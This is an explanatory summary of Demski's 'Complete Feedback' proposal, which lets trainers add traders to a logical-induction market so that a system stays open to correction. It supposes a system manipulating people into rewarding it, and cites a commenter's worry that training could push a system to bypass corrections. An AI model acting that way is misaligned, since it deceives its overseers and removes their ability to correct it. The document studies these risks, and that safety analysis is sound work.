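Demski's later *Complete Feedback* (2024) also aims to keep everything open to correction, but it uses *logical induction* instead of quantilizers. In logical induction, simulated traders bet on statements, and the market prices serve as probabilities. Feedback is complete if the person training the system can add any trader to this market.

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives people less control, because rewards can't rule out the hypothesis that whatever earns reward is good. A system that acts on this hypothesis may manipulate people into rewarding it. With complete feedback, people could add a trader that bets against the hypothesis. The system would also need to learn which feedback is *legitimate*, so that it doesn't trust approval it could get by manipulation. Demski considers complete feedback necessary for safety in some sense, but far from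 sufficient.

One commenter worried that people's corrections would work against the training process. If training constantly pushes the system towards better predictions, and a correction makes its predictions worse, training may lead the system to bypass the correction. The commenter did not have this concern about feedback used only to choose between equally accurate predictions. For example, a system may be one that will stand up if it expects to stand up and stay seated if it expects to stay seated.

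Complete feedback would let people tell a system anything, but it wouldn't help them work out what to say. A judge who has never noticed that hurried approvals are misleading won't think to add a trader that bets against them.
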